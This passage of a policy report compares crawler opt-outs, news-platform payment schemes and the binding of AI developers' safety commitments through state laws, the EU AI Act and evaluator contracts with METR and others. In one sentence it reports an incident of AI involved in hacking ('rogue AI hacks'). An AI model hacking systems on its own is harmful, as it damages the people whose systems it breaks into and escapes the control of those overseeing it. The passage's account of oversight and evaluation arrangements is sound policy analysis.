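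Some critics think restricting crawlers does more harm than scraping does. Tori Noble argued on Techdirt in June 2026 that journalists, security researchers and the Internet Archive also depend on automated access. Networks can make exceptions for them, but a small research project is less likely than Google to get one.

### Europe gives the request legal force

The EU's 2019 copyright directive, which created the press publishers' right, also covers text and data mining (copying works to analyse them by computer). Anyone may mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right to do so. For material on the open web, the owner should make this reservation in machine-readable form. If the reservation is valid, a commercial AI developer needs permission to mine the work.

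The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to show compliance. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to use crawlers that follow robots.txt, to respect other widely used machine-readable signals and not to get round paywalls. Most of the largest American and European developers signed the Code, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026). Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety, but the duty in the Act still applies to both.

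The directive's weakness is that it doesn't list the signals that count. In March 2026 the IPTC, the news industry's standards body, recommended thirteen techniques to publishers who wanted to opt out (*AI preferences and opt-out signals*). Judges in Hamburg have differed over whether a sentence in a website's terms of use is enough. In 2024 a court hearing a photographer's claim against LAION, which compiles image datasets, leaned towards saying it was. The appeal court later held that the sentence had not been machine-readable when LAION copied the picture in 2021.

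A robots.txt file also protects only the site that posts it. If another site republishes an article without a reservation, a crawler can collect it there. Like the German press right of 2013, the opt-out lets a publisher refuse but does not oblige anyone to make an offer.

### One signal for every crawler

The IETF's AI Preferences group was set up partly to meet the need for an agreed signal, and it has worked on a common vocabulary for nearly two years. The group does not build enforcement mechanisms, and by March 2026 an attempt to close its main drafts had failed for lack of consensus, according to the group's notes. Cooper writes that members have made progress on defining "AI training" and have mostly settled on a definition of "search". They still disagree about using pages to answer questions, which is the use publishers now care about most.

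On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for Kelley's proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, which would let a site name a purpose in robots.txt instead of a crawler. In the newspaper's example, a label for AI training would replace "GPTBot", and the same three lines would opt the site out of training by every participating company. Owners would no longer need to keep up with a growing list of crawlers. Microsoft will honour the signal from 1 February 2027 and Google plans to from early 2027. OpenAI promised support "in the coming months", and Anthropic has started work but given no date, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*.

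The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, and OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls it a "voluntary effort". Meta has not committed to it. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive called the proposal "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to stop buying from third-party scrapers. Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' standards coalition, objects that the proposal treats silence as consent. It also does not separate search from AI use, although the two companies that control nearly all web search support it.

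Bannister's criticism is fair, but the signal could have more force in Europe than its sponsors' wording suggests. Once a company has announced that its crawlers read a signal, it can hardly argue that the signal is not machine-readable. Google has also issued such refusals itself, using its robots.txt file in November to tell 41 AI crawlers to keep out of parts of Google Maps (Rijo, 2026, *Google blocks 41 AI crawlers from Maps in its own robots.txt*).

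Other schemes let publishers attach terms to a refusal. With Really Simple Licensing, a publisher can link its robots.txt file to a price list for AI use. Cloudflare manages robots.txt files for customers and adds a line stating separate preferences for search, AI answers and AI training, according to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026). Both schemes make a publisher's wishes clearer, but in the United States a company that ignores them still owes nothing unless its copying infringes copyright, which is the question before Stein.

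### What refusing costs

Zhao and Berman compared publishers that blocked AI crawlers at different times with those that had not yet done so, using the same method as the studies of Google News in Spain. Large publishers lost traffic after blocking the crawlers. In an early version of the study, they estimated the loss at about 23 per cent of all visits and 14 per cent of visits by people.

The size of that loss is surprising, because chatbots sent publishers few readers in those years. Publishers choose when to block, and one that expects to lose readers to AI may block sooner, which would make blocking look more harmful than it is. The researchers checked for differences in earlier trends, but such checks cannot rule out that publishers acted on private expectations. Even if the true loss is much smaller, a publisher that refuses alone is in much the same position as Axel Springer was when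 it held out against Google.

### A request addressed to nobody in particular

Wikimedia can cut off a customer that breaks its contract, and the customer knows what it would lose. A single site that refuses a crawler has already withheld everything it could offer, so it has no further penalty to impose. If sites close in response to bad behaviour, every AI developer is harmed, including those that complied. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) models this process, in which the best publishers close first, lowering the quality of what remains.

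A network company can change the calculation by acting for many sites at once. Suppose it serves 1,000 sites. Copying a site's existing pages is worth 1 to a crawler's operator, and continued access to its fresh pages is worth 0.1 a year, or 0.4 in all if d is 0.8. If 100 sites refuse, the operator gains 100 by copying them anyway. If the network then shuts the crawler out of all 1,000, the operator loses fresh pages worth 360 from the 900 that had allowed it, so obeying is the better choice.

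The size of the penalty depends on how many sites allow crawling. If 300 refuse, a crawler gains 300 by ignoring them and loses only 280, so the threat fails. It also fails with 100 refusals if the network catches only one breach in four, because the effective gain is then 400. Across the top million sites, 10.6 per cent refuse GPTBot, which is well within the range where such a threat could work. The rate among large news publishers is far outside that range, so a network that served only newspapers would have little leverage.

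A law does not need this leverage, because it can penalize each breach. But a regulator or court still has to identify who copied the pages. The companies that signed the Code and announced support for the shared signal are easy to find and have reputations to protect. Scrapers that pose as home users and sell what they collect have made no such promises, and a publisher may never learn who they are.

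## Which pressures best explain the moves from goodwill to contract?

A grievance alone isn't enough to secure payment. Website owners who rely on robots.txt have many of the grievances that led Wikimedia and the newspapers to ask for money, but in the United States they still have no claim against a crawler that ignores the file. The table rates the seven pressures in ten cases. "Yes" means the pressure was strong before the outcome, "part" means it was weak, late or limited to some of the parties, and a dash means it played little or no role. The "law or bill" column counts both statutes in force and threatened ones.

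| Case | Cost to the source | Lost readers | Legal risk | Power to withhold | Need for a guarantee | Rival buyers | Law or bill | Result | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia | Part | Part | – | Part | Yes | – | – | Paid service contracts | Either party, in court |
| Germany | – | – | Part | Part | – | – | Yes | Free licences | Nobody: no payment was due |
| Spain | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | Google News closed until 2022 | Nobody, once the service had gone |
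| France | – | – | Yes | Part | – | – | Yes | Paid agreements under a regulator's orders | Competition authority, and Arcom under the 2026 law |
| Australia 2021 | – | – | – | – | – | Part | Yes | About 36 contracts with end dates | Each publisher, until its contract ended |
| Australia 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | Charge that contracts reduce | Tax office and courts |
| Canada, Google | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | C$100 million a year for newsrooms | CRTC |
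| Canada, Meta | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | News blocked since 2023 | Nobody, unless the CRTC finds that Meta still carries news |
| AI news licences | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | – | Private licences, mostly with large publishers | Either party, in court |
| robots.txt | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | – | – | Part | A request in the US, some legal force in the EU | European courts and the Commission |

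The ratings are rough judgements, and another reader could fairly change several of the "part" entries.

### No pressure works everywhere

In six of the ten cases, companies pay or owe money under enforceable terms: Wikimedia, France, the two Australian laws, Canada with Google, and the AI licences. None of the seven pressures was present in all six.

Legislation comes closest to explaining the moves to contract. It was present in four of the six, but also in three of the cases that ended without payment. A law or a serious bill gets a platform's attention but doesn't settle whether the platform will pay. Legal risk has the same weakness as an explanation. Spanish publishers had an unwaivable right to a fee and received nothing from Google News, while French publishers had a vaguer right and eventually got paid.

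Rising costs and lost readers help to explain when a source starts to complain or ration access, as Wikimedia did in 2026. They do not give the buyer a reason to pay, because they hurt only the source. Website owners who post robots.txt files face both pressures and have gained the least.

Withholding content puts pressure on a buyer only if the buyer would miss it. Axel Springer withheld its extracts from Google for two weeks and then gave in. A chatbot would lose more without fresh articles than Google did without those extracts. Wikimedia, however, earns money from text that it cannot withhold.

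Only the AI licences clearly had rival buyers. The closest equivalent elsewhere was Microsoft's offer of Bing to Australia, which weakened Google's threat to leave.

A buyer's need for a guarantee is the only pressure absent from every failed case. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the pressure appears in only two cases and a company that wants a guaranteed supply already values that supply.

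### What a platform loses by walking away

In the six cases where a company paid, walking away would have meant losing something it cared about, such as a reliable feed or its search results, or facing a fine or a tax bill. In Germany, Spain and Canada (with Meta), the platform could stop using the material and lose little, and an American crawler can ignore robots.txt with little consequence.

This explanation risks being circular, since one can always say that a company that left must have had little to lose by leaving. Two comparisons make it more convincing. In Canada, Google and Meta faced the same Act in the same year, and only Google paid. In Spain, Google instead closed its news service, which carried no advertising, and could still keep newspapers in its search results. The Canadian law covered the search engine too.

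Other evidence about Meta does not depend on its decision. Parker and colleagues found that Facebook's Canadian users carried on much as before after the block. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that Facebook's algorithm had also been making news less visible since 2021. Meta may have had other reasons for that change, but it left the company with less to lose by leaving. When a threat takes years to develop, a platform has time to reduce its reliance on the material.

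How much Google would lose by leaving is harder to judge. The European test barely affected its search engine, but Discover, the feed of suggested articles on Google's apps, lost about 5.5 per cent of its daily users, according to Maher (2025), in *Google news revenue research ‘self serving’, ‘pure propaganda’ say industry experts*. Thomas Höppner, a lawyer who is suing Google on behalf of British publishers, argued on LinkedIn that the test's design made it worthless as evidence, because users of a near-monopoly had no alternative and did not know what was missing. Google has since published an outside firm's confirmation that it ran the test and did the sums correctly (Liu (2025), in *Our experiment on the value of European news content*), but this does not address Höppner's objection to the design.

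His objection is awkward for publishers. If people stay with Google because they have nowhere else to go, Google can drop news and lose little for as long as that remains true. Competition between search engines would then help publishers more than another bargaining law, because Google would lose more by dropping news.

Economic theory points the same way. Sandrini and Somogyi (2026), in *News media bargaining codes*, model a social network that pays a news site a rate for each unit of news. The site produces more as the rate rises, and the extra news attracts users whom the network can show advertisements. Take a simple case in which each unit of news earns the network 10, the site has no other income, and the cost of producing one more unit rises by 2 with every unit. The site then produces half as many units as the rate:

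| Rate per unit | Units of news | Network's extra revenue | Payment to the site | Network's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 12 | 6 | 60 | 72 | −12 |

Without a law, the network chooses a rate of 5, so some voluntary payment makes commercial sense. Sandrini and Somogyi think this fits schemes such as News Showcase. A law can raise the rate to 10, which quadruples the payment. Above 10, the network does better without news, so its threat to remove news becomes credible. The best rate for society is above 10, so a legislator who sets that rate will lead the network to remove news.

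The model depends on news attracting users. If it attracts hardly any, as Meta's experience in Canada suggests, both the voluntary rate and the limit fall close to zero. The limit also exists only if the network can stop paying by dropping news. The French order removed that option during negotiations, and the Australian charge of 2026 removed it permanently.

Where a law requires platforms to pay if they carry news, whether they pay or withdraw therefore depends on how much they would lose by leaving. This does not explain Wikimedia's contracts, because nobody threatened the buyers.

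### The guarantee path and the threat path

Google became a Wikimedia customer in 2022, although it faced no pending bill or threat of a lawsuit and the licence already let it copy everything. This shows that goodwill can harden into a contract without a legal threat. On this guarantee path, the buyer wants a contract because goodwill cannot give it a supplier who answers for failures. The terms describe a service that the seller has to keep providing. The free alternative limits the price, which helps to explain why Wikimedia Enterprise still brings in only 4 per cent of the Foundation's revenue.

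On the threat path, the buyer signs a contract it doesn't want because the alternative looks worse. That alternative was a fine in France and arbitration in Australia and Canada. The publisher often has to deliver little in return. Canadian newsrooms, for example, receive Google's money according to how many journalists they employ, regardless of how Google uses their articles.

A buyer on the guarantee path pays for as long as it needs the service, while payment on the threat path tends to last as long as the threat. California's fund shrank once the bill was no longer pending, and Meta let its Australian contracts lapse when it no longer feared designation. Google has kept paying French publishers under an order and commitments that remained in force.

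Crabbe-Field and Sivarajah (2025), in *Canada's News Bargaining Code*, a history of the Canadian law based partly on interviews, make a related distinction between funds. Google's Canadian payments come with public rules and a regulator, whereas Google entered its Californian deal voluntarily and could leave as easily. They concede that by then the final regulations had turned the Canadian law from a bargaining law into a regulated fund, and larger publishers regretted losing their private deals.

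The 2021 Australian code lies between the two kinds of fund. Publishers could enforce their contracts, but a platform that avoided designation had no duty to share information with a regulator. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Australia Comparison* says this may be one reason platforms seemed to prefer the Australian model. The Canadian government had its own law to defend, but its description of the Australian one is accurate.

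Digital Content Next (2026), a trade body for publishers, defends bargaining laws as temporary measures to get publishers paid while slow competition cases proceed. Competition law can be faster than that. France's competition authority issued interim orders nine months after the new right became law, although publishers waited much longer for reliable payment.

AI licences combine the two paths, since many give the company both fresh text and protection from lawsuits. When the legal danger recedes, the change in prices will show which matters more. Meta signed a deal with News Corp after Meta's court victory, which suggests that some licences would survive.

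### Payment as influence

Some scholars doubt that these payments are really prices and see them as a way to win allies in the press and head off laws. Political economists call it "regulatory capture" when an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees, and media scholars have extended the idea to newsrooms that depend on platforms for money and tools.

*Funding Intermediaries* (Papaevangelou, 2024) describes the grants from Google and Facebook as a strategy to capture journalism. Third parties often helped to run the programmes by reviewing applications or passing on the money, and Papaevangelou identified 45 of them, from universities to journalism associations. In *Journalism, Platforms, and the Challenges of Public Policy*, Papaevangelou wrote that the platforms presented their grants as remedies for a crisis while ensuring that the remedies involved their own products. *Google's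 Media Takeover*, by the watchdog Tech Transparency Project, tallied more than half a billion dollars in grants and found that Google's spending followed regulatory threats and shifted from Europe to the United States as criticism grew there.

The threat path would produce the same timing, so timing cannot show whether a payment buys influence or settles a demand. The two differ in what the platform gets. There is fairly good evidence that money has bought delay. French publishers dropped their demand for a fee when Google created its fund in 2013, and France did not give them a right to a fee until six years later. California's legislators gave up a bill in exchange for a fund.

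Evidence that the money has silenced publishers is weaker. French publishers took Google to the competition authority despite the fund. Australian media executives praised Google in April 2026, which a critic could fairly cite, but in the same statement they urged parliament to pass a law that would bind the company. Influence over individual stories would be harder to detect, because a newsroom that quietly dropped an investigation would leave little trace.

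The critics are right that payment is a poor measure of success. The 2013 fund was a good outcome for Google even though publishers received €60 million. They are also right that designs differ in whether a platform can choose its recipients, and so reward friends. *News publishers, digital platforms, and bargaining codes* (Colangelo, 2025) cites research suggesting that Google and Meta largely decided whom to fund, and by how much, under the 2021 Australian code. A formula based on headcount removes that choice, but Australia's 2026 charge partly restores it because each platform picks the publishers it signs with.

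Anya Schiffrin, a media scholar at Columbia University, helped draft principles for platforms' payments to publishers that would require platforms to be open about the payments and publishers to spend the money on news (Poynter (2024)). She also co-wrote the best-known estimate that platforms owe publishers billions, so someone can criticize how platforms pay without thinking they should pay less.

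### Who owes whom?

Colangelo thinks that the demand for payment rests on a myth, namely that platforms take a free ride on publishers' reporting. Whether extracts cost publishers more readers than links bring them is a question of fact, and Colangelo lists five studies that found no free-riding. Two of them examined the closure of Google News in Spain. Three others add different evidence:

- When a dispute removed the Associated Press's articles from Google News for seven weeks, Chiou and Tucker found that the aggregator and news sites complemented each other.
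- When Google added a permanent strip of local links to the Google News front page, George and Hogendorn found that visits to local outlets rose, both in number and as a share of the total.
- Brazil's competition authority concluded in 2023 that snippets tend to increase traffic to news sites.

Colangelo argues that, on this evidence, platforms might even deserve payment from publishers. The earlier French example gives this some support, since an equal split would have had the newspaper paying the search engine. But the studies measure traffic, and proof that publishers gain does not settle how the two sides should divide what they gain together. All of the data also predate AI summaries. Sandrini and Somogyi argue that if readers can get more of the news without clicking, the news site earns less and invests less in reporting, and readers sometimes end up worse off despite the added convenience.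 Traffic studies lasting a few weeks would miss this harm.

Colangelo's best argument is that Australia's charge applies even to platforms that carry no news, which suggests that legislators cared more about funding journalism than about making platforms repay a debt. The International Center for Law & Economics supported Colangelo's study and receives money from companies on more than one side of the argument.

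At the other extreme, *Paying for News* (Holder, Tabakovic and colleagues, 2023), a white paper partly funded by the Omidyar Network, estimated that Google and Meta owe American publishers between $11.9 billion and $13.9 billion a year. Google would owe about $10 billion, or 17.5 per cent of its search revenue, and Meta nearly $2 billion, or 6.6 per cent of its revenue (Luhn, in *UH Finance Expert Estimates Tech Giants Google and Meta Owe News Publishers*). These amounts are roughly half of what the white paper estimates the two companies earn from news, in effect an equal split with publishers.

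An equal split at 17.5 per cent implies that news accounts for about 35 per cent of Google's American search revenue. Yet only 2.4 per cent of American searches in a panel of 130,000 devices concerned news and media, and Google puts the worldwide share below 2 per cent. News may also improve the answers to other searches and make people trust the search engine more, as a Swiss experiment commissioned by publishers found, but these effects would have to be very large to close the gap. Google's own figure of nearly zero is probably too low, since its test left foreign outlets, YouTube and Wikipedia available as substitutes.

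Better data could narrow the range, but platforms and publishers never released theirs in any country, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank. Most studies therefore came from researchers with ties to one side, who had to rely on plausible assumptions. The same argument has begun over AI summaries, with publishers expecting fewer clicks and Google claiming that links inside the summaries get more (ICLE).

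Whoever is right, the merits do not explain which arrangements became binding. Publishers in Germany, Spain and France had much the same case against Google but got very different results. The law review essay *Failing to Save the Press* attributes the failure of publishers' rights to publishers' weak bargaining position, and calls this way of funding journalism "fatally ineffective". That judgment fits Germany and Spain well but is too strong for France, where the regulator's orders partly made up for the publishers' weak position.

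### Few cases, and hardly independent ones

Seven pressures, each either present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, but there are only ten cases. Google is a party in seven of those cases, so any pattern may reflect one company's habits.

The laws are not independent either. Canada's government named the Australian code as its closest model in its official impact analysis, and Colangelo also traces features of the Belgian, Czech, Greek and Italian rules to the code. Platforms reused their tactics too. Crabbe-Field and Sivarajah report that Google has threatened to stop linking to news in New Zealand if a similar bill passes there. Canada in 2023 therefore looks more like a repeat of Australia in 2021, with parties who remembered what had happened there, than a separate case.

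Comparative research has concentrated on bargaining laws. *Digital platforms and the future of news* (Flew, Iosifidis and colleagues, 2023) compares Australia with Canada, and Colangelo adds Britain and several EU members. Researchers who compare only countries with such laws will tend to overrate the role of legislation, because their sample leaves out contracts like Wikimedia's.

Secret terms weaken the comparison further. Contracts signed for a guarantee should differ from contracts signed under threat, but outsiders can't read most of them and have to infer the motive from timing and press reports.

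The largest gap in the evidence concerns publishers with no deal. The University of Sydney's *Australia’s News Media Bargaining Code* (2024) estimates that deals under the 2021 code covered about 61 per cent of the market. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) reports that local papers, minority-language outlets and regional broadcasters are almost entirely absent from AI licensing.

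Brookings also found that a licence did not protect publishers from losing readers. Publishers with direct AI deals at first got many more clicks from AI answers than those without, but their click-through rates fell about sixfold by the end of 2025, almost erasing the advantage. Publishers without deals got fewer clicks throughout, though their rates fell by a smaller proportion. Brookings receives money from Google and Microsoft, and its article criticises both.

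Informal arrangements probably become binding less often than the ten cases suggest, because those that stayed informal are easy to overlook. A local newspaper that asked a platform for money and got no reply, for example, leaves no contract, complaint or court file.

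## Which voluntary AI safety commitments have become enforceable, and how?

AI developers' first safety promises resembled Google's early grants to newsrooms. The companies made them in public, under some political pressure, and gave nobody a right to enforce them. Since then California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have turned parts of those promises into legal duties, and some developers have signed contracts with outside testers. In February 2026, however, Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop building more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind.

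### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have testers attack their models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to publicly report what their models could and could not do. They also promised to guard their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

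The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's best, so a company that never overtook its rivals could argue that it had promised nothing. The September version compared each new model with the company's own previous best. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East each promised to publish a safety framework. The framework would describe which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, what it will do if it finds them, and the level at which a risk becomes intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. But each company set its own levels, and the companies agreed to outside evaluation only "as appropriate".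 By late 2025, 20 companies had signed, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted 12 published frameworks.

### Did they keep their word?

In the most detailed check, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the pledges' own wording to divide the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reported its models' limitations or had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence.

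The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how scores zero, though some secrecy about security is sensible. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, and several other companies build few large models of their own. A high score doesn't show that the pledge changed what a company did, since OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models anyway. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the pledges'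 design, because nobody was assigned to monitor them and companies did not have to say how they had met them.

The Seoul promises had the same weakness. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish details of its safety tests until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing it of breaking its commitment. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and no one had the authority to decide who was right.

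### Statutes that make companies follow their own documents

California was the first American state to give safety frameworks legal force. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. A year later he signed SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

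According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The same penalties apply to false and misleading statements. The law also protects employees who report dangers. By Malcomson's reasoning, this protection matters as much as the fine, because a developer is more likely to keep a promise if employees can safely report a broken one.

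The fine alone is a weak deterrent. If a developer could earn an extra $20 million by skipping a promised test and releasing its model two weeks early, with a 50% chance of being caught, its expected fine would be at most $0.5 million for one violation and $5 million for ten. Keeping the promise would make financial sense only if the developer also feared for its reputation or expected stricter laws to follow.

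When a company must follow its own framework, the framework's wording becomes important. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied this, saying that the passage was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also act on its own for long periods. Before 2026 such a dispute would have been about the company's sincerity, but now the attorney general could take it to court. No such case appears to be public. On the scales of Abbott and colleagues, obligation and delegation have both risen, while precision still depends on the company that writes the framework.

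SB 53 did not cover an incident in which OpenAI's AI was involved in hacking, and the law's author, Scott Wiener, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, so a break-in that only exposes data can fall outside them. When Newsom signed the bill, critics complained that lobbying by technology companies had weakened it (Winshell, 2025, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*).

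*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, defends the approach as a way to collect evidence before writing stricter rules. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. But the report finds that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents. One person who worked on the report has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

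New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk. The amendments brought the Act closer to California's law by adopting the same $500 million threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so that a first violation now costs up to $1 million instead of $10 million and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York went further than California by allowing its Department of Financial Services to write detailed rules under the Act, as Davis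 Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The department can therefore make vague duties more precise without a new law.

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in mid-2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Advocates had asked for audits in California and New York but failed both times. OpenAI has endorsed the three states' common approach as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". A company can satisfy three similar laws with one set of documents, so it may prefer them to a fourth that is different.

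### The European Union judges the precautions themselves

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on AI developers whether or not they have promised to meet them. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must assess and reduce the serious risks their models pose, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. It can also order a company to restrict a model or take it off the market.

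The Code of Practice, whose copyright chapter covers crawlers, also has a safety and security chapter that turns the Act's broad duties into specific steps. A company that signs it writes a framework, sets levels of acceptable risk, and sends the Commission a report on each model before releasing it in Europe. The chapter closely resembles the Seoul promises, except that companies report to a regulator. Meta did not sign, so it has to show in some other way that its precautions are adequate.

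| Law | What a large developer must do | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it, report incidents, make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | In force from January 2027 |
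| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, with an independent audit | Similar to the other two states | Not compared here | Enacted in mid-2026 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026 |

For a developer with revenue of $40 billion, the maximum European fine is $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times the Californian penalty for one violation. The Commission may never impose a fine near that size, and no fine for a safety breach appears to be public so far. But a developer that ignored the Californian fine in the example above could not ignore the European one.

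Most developers want to sell in all these places, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center says many will probably comply with the strictest common standard everywhere. The three state laws could then work as a national standard without an act of Congress.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

The federal government has tried to stop this. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the act. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicted with federal law or the constitution. In August, KPMG (2026) still described such a challenge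 as a possibility.

Members of Congress have drafted two bills that would override the states directly. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, it would require audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

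A Senate draft is stricter on developers. It would require them to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though that decision could be challenged in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) takes these terms from Reuters, which cited two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. By mid-September the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December.

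Overriding state laws could strengthen or weaken the companies' commitments, depending on what replaces those laws. The Senate draft would replace developers' duty to follow their own frameworks with something much closer to a licence. A federal law that blocked state laws and put little in their place would again leave developers bound mainly by their own pledges.

### Contracts with testers

A developer can also bind itself by contract, for example by giving outside testers a right to see its models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar ones in May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The agreements let government staff test models for national security risks before release, sometimes in classified settings. They made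 the White House promise of external red-teaming more concrete, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes them as voluntary. Their full text is not public, and nothing reported suggests that CAISI can block a release or punish a company that stops cooperating.

Agreements with private testers have changed more, particularly on what the testers may publish. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the most capable internal models of several developers and read the models' unedited reasoning. Each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. A company could therefore block publication of the non-public evidence for a finding it disliked, though it could not control METR's opinion.

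In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to stronger terms, giving six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools, much as if they worked for the company (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though the company can require them to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of what testers see could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. The post adds that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

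Anthropic also presented the arrangement as a way of keeping two recent promises. In September it had committed to stronger outside assessment, and it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

On 5 November, METR published its first assessment under these terms, on how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the removals protected information that could speed up rival developers. METR had kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

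Without that right to disclose, readers would have assumed that the published evidence was all the evidence. But they still have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert who wanted to argue for a different one could not see that evidence.

OpenAI announced in a November 2026 post, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it had signed its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models for safety problems. Each organisation works within an agreed scope.

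| Arrangement | Right to publish | What the company may remove | Delay or veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's risk report on several developers, early 2026 | METR wrote the public report | Any non-public information that the company did not approve | No veto over METR's own conclusions reported |
| METR staff at Anthropic, October 2026 | METR publishes its findings and can disclose that there are redactions | Non-public information | No veto |
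| Four assessors at OpenAI, November 2026 | Each publishes independently | Confidential information | OpenAI can request a delay |

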